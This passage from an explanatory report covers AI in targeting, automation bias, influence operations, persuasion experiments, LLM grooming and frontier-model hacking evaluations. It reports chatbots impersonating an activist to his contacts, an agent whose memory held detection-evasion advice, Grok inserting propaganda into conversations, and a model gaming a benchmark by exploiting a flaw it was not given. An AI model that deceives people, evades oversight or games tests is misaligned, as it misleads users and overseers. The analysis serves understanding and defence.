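As with attempts to name anonymous accounts, even a very accurate search for something rare can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 accounts on a network are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
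| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1 per cent, are correct. An analyst who needs ten minutes to examine each flag will take about 42 working weeks to get through them all. Network defenders who sort security alerts have the same problem.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it has the same error rates and looks only at the flagged accounts, it keeps 98 of the 99 hostile accounts but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about half of the accounts still flagged are hostile. A third such check would raise this share to about 99 per cent.

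The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that an account is hostile start at 1 to 9,999, since there is one hostile account for every 9,999 harmless ones. Each flag multiplies these odds by 99, which is the detection rate (99 per cent) divided by the false-alarm rate (1 per cent). The odds are therefore 1 to 101 after one flag, 99 to 101 after two, and about 97 to 1 after three.

The second check is independent if it is no more likely to flag a harmless account when the first check has wrongly flagged it. Checks that share data are usually not independent. If an old phone record caused the first false alarm, a second program that reads the same record will probably raise it again. The next table assumes that the second check repeats every false alarm that comes from shared data and 1 per cent of the others.

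| False alarms caused by shared data | False alarms left after the second check | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 2% |
| All | 9,999 | 1% |

A second check loses most of its benefit if it shares even a little data with the first. Two systems from different companies are not independent if both use the same watch list, nor are two analysts who read the same AI summary. A useful second check needs a different source, such as a new photograph or a person who knows the area.

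Analysts can also reduce false flags by searching a smaller group. If an investigation has already narrowed the million accounts to 1,000 that include all 100 hostile ones, the same detector gives 99 correct flags and 9 false ones. In practice, analysts seldom know how many hostile accounts there are or how often the detector is wrong on current data.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, and that questions remain about Maven's role.

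The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* by Erfan (2026) reports that these officials blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Its headline goes too far, since the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published the review. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility by September 2026.

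US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. Palantir has changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch an old date or a contradiction between two files, but it will not help when all the files are outdated and agree with each other, because Maven would be checking the same data again. Someone would then need to get a new image of the building.

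### Experiments on trust in machine advice

A person who approves each recommendation is supposed to catch errors like these. That person can fail through automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that deserves trust.

Both relying on automated systems and rejecting their output have contributed to deaths. In 2003, when established practice was to leave the Patriot missile system on its automatic settings, failures in its automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

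In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features explained beforehand. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and whether the advice was correct.

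People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these percentages include changes from wrong to right. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

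In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
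| Predicted rate of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. Across all rounds, they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may be the reason, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, but the difference between the groups remained after statistically adjusting for this.

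The last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues treat as algorithm aversion, is weaker evidence. The 516 cadet rounds they counted are about as many as one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. The figure therefore probably includes many rounds in which cadets were already right, agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

Other research suggests when over-trust gets worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more such errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Making a system more reliable may therefore make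 its users less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

None of these participants was an officer in the tenth hour of a shift, and the aircraft test gave people something to compare the advice with. An analyst who reads an AI summary of 300 intercepts has nothing to compare it with unless they open the intercepts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, which is plausible but not an experimental result.

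### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 fits Pfaff's warning. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the Iran war, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false. An analyst had used AI to produce it. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one source thought the incident had almost started a war.

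This account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public does not know what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered or how the error was discovered.

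The people who acted on the report also failed to notice the error, which was discovered later. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. Schneider said that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

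### Fewer missed warnings or hidden doubts

Supporters of AI analysis can point out that the alternative is often no analysis. Analysts who stop at the 500th intercept of the day will miss a warning in the 9,000th, and when they are tired they miss things that software would flag. AI could also protect civilians. The Belfer Center describes systems that look for people passing through a target area, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they find either.

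Critics answer that the time saved goes into more strikes instead of better checks. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, though each target may have received more attention than that, since many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets beforehand. But former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up. Critics at a Washington hearing made a similar point, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

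The supporters' case is strongest for sorting and translation, where an analyst can check the original and a mistake wastes a few minutes. It is weakest where the results of several steps reach a commander as one recommendation with a deadline. The commander then needs to see how old each source is, which sources are independent and what evidence contradicts the recommendation. Outsiders cannot judge whether AI has made strikes more accurate until armed forces publish how often their targets turn out to be wrong.

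When armed forces choose the wrong target, they can kill civilians, waste a missile or attack their own side. A false warning can be worse. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had a reason to doubt the computer and enough time to act on that doubt, but an officer who sees only a confident summary may have neither.

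Civilians face wrongful suspicion, often without knowing it. Clearview AI, a US company that has offered Ukraine its facial recognition system, says it holds 10 billion images of faces, but Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear. Soldiers could use it to screen people at checkpoints, where most matches could be false because nearly everyone is harmless, as in the example of the million accounts. Risk scores like Lavender's can also cast suspicion on people who flee bombing, because Lavender counts frequent changes of address.

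## Dissemination: producing and spreading messages

Governments spread messages to change what other people believe or do. AI has made these messages very cheap to produce, but it has done much less to get people to read them. Experts disagree about how much that limits AI propaganda.

### How an influence operation works

The operator of an influence operation chooses an audience, writes messages for it, sets up accounts or websites, posts the messages, answers replies and measures the results. In 2026 Anthropic banned the makers of a system that did most of this for elections in Malaysia. Anthropic traced the system to a technology company in Istanbul that sold clients access to it. The makers had loaded census data and millions of voter records into the system so they could aim messages about race, religion and royalty at each of the 222 parliamentary constituencies.

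Writing and translating have become the easiest steps. Claude rewrote real news reports for the Malaysian system's own fake news site, which published them under invented bylines. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story to suit opposite political views. In Bangladesh, one person's program requested fabricated news from Claude for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions.

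Accounts take more effort, because social media companies look for fake ones. The Malaysian system's roughly 1,000 fake accounts on X behaved like ordinary users for a while before posting propaganda, and the software regularly changed the internet addresses they used. AI can write that software and the accounts' small talk, but the operator still loses the accounts if X detects them.

Answering replies used to require staff who knew the language and the subject. A network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, instead had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that Claude was writing the messages.

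High counts of likes and views may satisfy a client even if no voter has read the messages. The Malaysian system counted both, but its users could also order artificial views, and one request was for a million of them on the prime minister's account.

Getting attention from real people remains the hard part of spreading a message. AI can multiply the number of posts, but people have no more time to read them than before, and a new fake news site competes with real news, entertainment and other propaganda.

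### Large operations with small audiences

AI companies rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. An operation in Category One stays within a single community on a single platform. Operations in higher categories have spread to more platforms and to real audiences.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills and criticised US tariffs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

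| Operation | What it produced | Known reach | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan pro-government campaign | Tweets in batches of 50 | No sign of real readers | 1 | Anthropic |
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 | OpenAI |
| LKM Company's news sites | 8,913 articles, and over 250 accounts to comment on them | Little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
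| International Burke Institute | A website, and posts on five platforms | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | Channels friendly to Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried some of it | 3 | Anthropic |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and news stories | Daily broadcasts on a local FM station | 4 | Anthropic |

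The operation with the widest reach in the table owed that reach to a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had set up in 2017, years before language models could write its scripts. Staff of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik also used Claude to write for channels that already had audiences, but one Telegram post that matched Claude's text had only about 2,000 views.

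These ratings may understate the problem. AI companies often stop an operation before it has had time to find an audience, and they cannot see operators who run their own models.

During the wars of 2026, two influence operations borrowed the authority of people or institutions that their audiences already trusted, which is one way to make up for having no following. In the Iran war, an Iranian propaganda body attributed false claims to the American research institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Its operator also wrote testimony on the war in Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, and the testimony did not mention the Emirates. False claims in wartime can push a government into a mistaken response.

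### DCWeekly and GoLaxy

The clearest field evidence that AI increases output comes from DCWeekly, a Russian propaganda outlet posing as a news website. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 of its articles from before and after 20 September 2023. Until then, the site had mostly copied articles from right-leaning outlets. Afterwards, its operators generally had AI rewrite the articles, which let them use more sources and adjust the tone. Output doubled and the articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out other causes, such as extra staff or money, and the articles could only influence people who read them.

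GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of a state research institute, has more ambitious plans. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes 399 pages of GoLaxy documents that two Vanderbilt University researchers discovered. The documents present a product called the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System". According to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents*, the company harvests data, builds detailed profiles of people and spreads AI-driven propaganda. DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that the profiles cover at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political and thought leaders.

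The researchers say GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy says it relies mainly on open data and does not specially collect data on US officials, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*. A company's own documents are good evidence of what it wants to build and sell, but much weaker evidence that its propaganda works, because companies tend to describe their products favourably.

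### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

AI can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot and then rated it again. Across 707 issues, the researchers told 19 language models which view to argue for. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

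The average gap was 9.4 points, after conversations of about nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

The experiments also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
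| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Two of these results go against common fears. Personal information helped very little, so tailoring messages to each voter may be less valuable than firms like GoLaxy suggest. Operators also do not need the largest models. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, picking the best of several replies raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

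Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model that was told to make things up was no more persuasive than before. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that has to make many claims may make more mistakes.

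*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and came almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

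The same study tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. Among participants the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

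### From a paid conversation to a social media feed

The researchers paid their participants, who had agreed to take part and typically talked for several minutes. Somebody scrolling through a feed can skip a post within a second, and the next post may argue the opposite. An experiment measures the effect of a conversation on people who have it, but a propagandist also needs to know how many people will have it:

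average change in opinion = share of the audience reached × average effect on those reached

If one person in 1,000 has a conversation that shifts their opinion by 10 points, average opinion moves by 0.01 points. A message that shifts people by only 1 point but reaches half the audience moves it by 0.5 points, 50 times as much.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conversations where people chose their own topics. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them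 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

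One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent never saw a mention. This cannot explain the whole gap. If the quiet persuasion affected only the 60 per cent who saw a mention, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a few passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a full argument does.

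A company could make its chatbot promote a view more forcefully, but people might notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. The experiment covered one little-discussed policy, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. Opinions about well-known politicians are probably harder to change.

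### The Pravda network and writing for machines

Another way to get attention is to write for chatbots and search engines, which already have huge audiences. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers tried to keep such propaganda out of its training data. Few people read these articles, and The Decoder reports that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seems to be aimed at chatbots instead, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

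Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. First, developers may collect propaganda pages as training data, and a model can learn a false claim that appears in the data often enough. This is slow, and developers can filter out known propaganda sites. Second, a chatbot that searches the web may find a propaganda page while answering a question, so a new article could affect answers soon after it appears. Wikipedia can help propaganda reach chatbots in both ways. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources.

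Searching is riskiest in what researchers call data voids, subjects about which reliable sources have written little. An invented event is a good example, since no serious newspaper covers it until a fact-checker denies it.

Two tests in 2025 gave very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. It found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, as quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The paper attributes most of these references to data voids and reports little evidence of successful grooming.

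The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard started from stories that the network had already spread, and these are more likely to fall into data voids. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, adds that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, while the academics published theirs in detail. Neither result shows how often ordinary users get such answers, because the researchers chose the questions. The network may still be worthwhile for its owners, since copying articles costs them little.

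### Swarms of AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a more serious threat. They expect groups of AI agents to work together under separate identities while imitating how people behave in groups. Most fake accounts are crude by comparison. Agents in a swarm could each have a personal history and writing style, make friends, disagree over details and learn from one another which messages work. They could influence people without winning an argument, because someone who would ignore a stranger's post may still be swayed if half of a local parents' group seems to share the same opinion.

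Parts of this already exist. The MEK-linked network used a shared AI agent whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and advice on avoiding detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The network also collected data from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran. Yet Anthropic placed the network only in Category Two, because it relied on the movement's own media and accounts to spread its material.

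Sceptics argue that propagandists have never lacked material. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still follow little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. An earlier commentary, *Misinformation reloaded*, also called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. Experience with Doppelganger, an older Russian operation, supports the sceptics. Analysts told CyberScoop that its posts got a handful of views each, even though many accounts were sharing them.

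The two sides disagree mainly about whether a swarm could get attention that ordinary fake accounts cannot. Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from posts and articles that people could easily ignore, whereas a swarm would join groups where people already talk to each other. But none of the influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in these reports shows that happening on a large scale.

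For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about national opinion, but it is weaker for small groups. An operator who wants to deceive thirty dissidents, or the officers of one military unit, does not need a mass audience. The activist's contacts were already paying attention to him, and the MEK-linked network exploited this by copying his account.

### Takedowns, provenance marks, labels and detection

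AI companies ban the accounts of influence operators, but the operators often find a way to continue. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), an Anthropic investigator said that some banned users had moved to open-source models. Other operators never depended on a company's service. A Russian operation called CopyCop launched more than 200 websites in 2025 using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes*. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a Chinese programme against critics abroad that combines locally run models with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

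Social media companies can still remove the accounts that spread the material, whichever model wrote it. AI companies can help them find those accounts. OpenAI, for example, uncovered the network around the Burke Institute after investigating some AI-generated posts.

Provenance marks record where content came from. A mark can be a signed note attached to a photograph or a faint pattern hidden in the image. Taking a screenshot usually removes the note, and someone who runs an open model can often switch off the pattern. Anthropic found that some operators removed identifying data from their files before delivery. Marks are therefore more useful for helping a photographer prove that a picture is real than for catching a forger, and a picture with a valid mark can still have a false caption.

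Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make readers more resistant to it, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports. This makes sense if people respond mainly to the claims in a message, as the chatbot experiments suggest. A label may still matter to readers who want to know who wrote something, but a propagandist is unlikely to add one.

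Tools for detecting AI-written text give uncertain results. Doppelganger's material scored high on such tools, but the analysts who studied it could not say for certain that AI had written it. The behaviour of accounts and websites often gives better clues. On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light instead of the German *Ampel*.

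A careful operator could use AI to correct such mistakes and vary the wording and timing. Technical links are harder to disguise. LKM's 70 sites looked independent, but Anthropic connected them all to one operator because they shared hosting.

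## Offensive cyber operations

Testers can measure hacking more directly than persuasion, because they can check whether a program got into a system. During 2026 the best AI models went from sometimes completing a simulated break-in to finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected software. Attackers also started using AI agents against many real organisations, though mostly with familiar methods.

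### What AI adds at each stage of an intrusion

An intruder first needs to know which of the target's systems are reachable from the internet. AI agents are good at finding them because the work is repetitive and a failed guess has little consequence. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses the US government's new official name for AI, describes agents that query many systems in quick succession and rapidly change any request that fails. An agent still can't attack a system it can't reach, and defenders who monitor requests can easily notice a sudden burst.

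The attacker next has to get in, often with a stolen or guessed password. The FBI found scripts that tried passwords on many accounts and checked which stolen log-ins still worked. AI mainly lets attackers make more of these attempts. A second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, stops many of them, however quickly an AI agent makes them.

An intruder without a password needs to find a vulnerability and a way to exploit it, and AI has become much better at both. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model that the company rates as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model gets this rating if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for zero-days in many hardened real-world systems (those with extra protections against intruders), or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

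OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but did not suggest where to look. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that version. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

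The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's last finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, possibly because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access and a large team of subagents, while Irregular cut it off from the internet. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Because OpenAI provided source code, which attackers can usually get only for open-source software, its results apply most directly to open-source targets.

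Scores on older tests can be misleading. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which requires exploits for 41 known flaws in part of a browser. But in one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two zero-days it had not been given.

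At least some models also find flaws more easily than they exploit them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at finding vulnerabilities but was well behind Claude Mythos 5 at turning them into attacks. A later model, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own cyber tests.

Once inside, the intruder looks for accounts with more privileges. The FBI warns that AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. A person could do the same but would take much longer to check all the combinations. In Irregular's short network-attack exercises, Astra succeeded every time and Sol 94 per cent of the time.

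Models have improved less at staying hidden. Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, and Sol in 51 per cent. Some attackers hardly try to hide. The FBI lists traffic and file names that contain "artex", the name of the attackers' tool.

In the last stage, the intruder acts on the target. AI agents are well suited to stealing data because they can sort what they find as they go, as the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 showed. Damaging machinery is harder because it requires knowledge that may not be on the network.

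### A break-in with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single skills and on whole operations. For single skills it uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

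To test whole operations, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Long operations are hard because one failure can end them. If each step succeeds with probability p, all 32 succeed with probability p³²:

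| Chance that each try succeeds | Whole operation, one try per step | Whole operation, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A retry helps so much because a step then fails only if both tries fail. If each try succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance of two failures is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Each step therefore succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and the chance that all 32 steps succeed is 0.9975³², or about 92 per cent.

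These figures assume that the steps are independent and that failures do not alert the defender. Suppose instead that each failed try raises the alarm with probability d, and that an alarm ends the operation. The chance of completing a step with one retry is then:

p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p

With p at 95 per cent, raising d from zero to 20 per cent lowers the chance of completing all 32 steps from 92 to 68 per cent. With d at 50 per cent, the chance is 43 per cent. If every failure raises the alarm, the retry does not help and the chance is 19 per cent, the same as without a retry. A defender can therefore gain a lot from noticing failed attempts, even if it cannot prevent the successful ones.

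The steps of a real operation are not independent either. An agent that misunderstands the network early on may carry the mistake into every later step and repeat it when it retries. But one stolen administrator's password can make the next ten steps easy.

The AISI results give a rough idea of how much the steps vary in difficulty. If all the steps were equally hard, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would correspond to a 96 per cent chance of completing each step. Failed attempts would then stop after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but it could also be that the model completed most steps easily and then got stuck on a few difficult ones.

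Operations against real organisations can last for weeks or months, during which passwords change and software gets updated. If an operation requires 200 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all without retries is only 13 per cent.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and models were not penalised for triggering alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

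Later models have done better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for Sol, and it solved nine of them at least once. As described earlier, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have also broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, though again with no security team watching.

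Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the importance of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reason to take its abilities less seriously, since it means that two companies had such a model.

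### How fast attack capability is growing

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. AISI also uses a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate. By that measure, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If time horizons grow at a steady rate, they follow the formula

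H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the time that has passed and T is the doubling time. Estimates of T have come down considerably:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | AISI's cyber tasks, estimated in November 2025 | 50% and 80% |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | AISI's cyber tasks, estimated in February 2026 | 80% |
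| 3.6 months | 10-fold | METR's tasks, mostly software, estimated in November 2026 | 50% |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), by the research non-profit METR. In a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slowest of these rates, an hour and a half at the middle one and 2 hours 40 minutes at the fastest.

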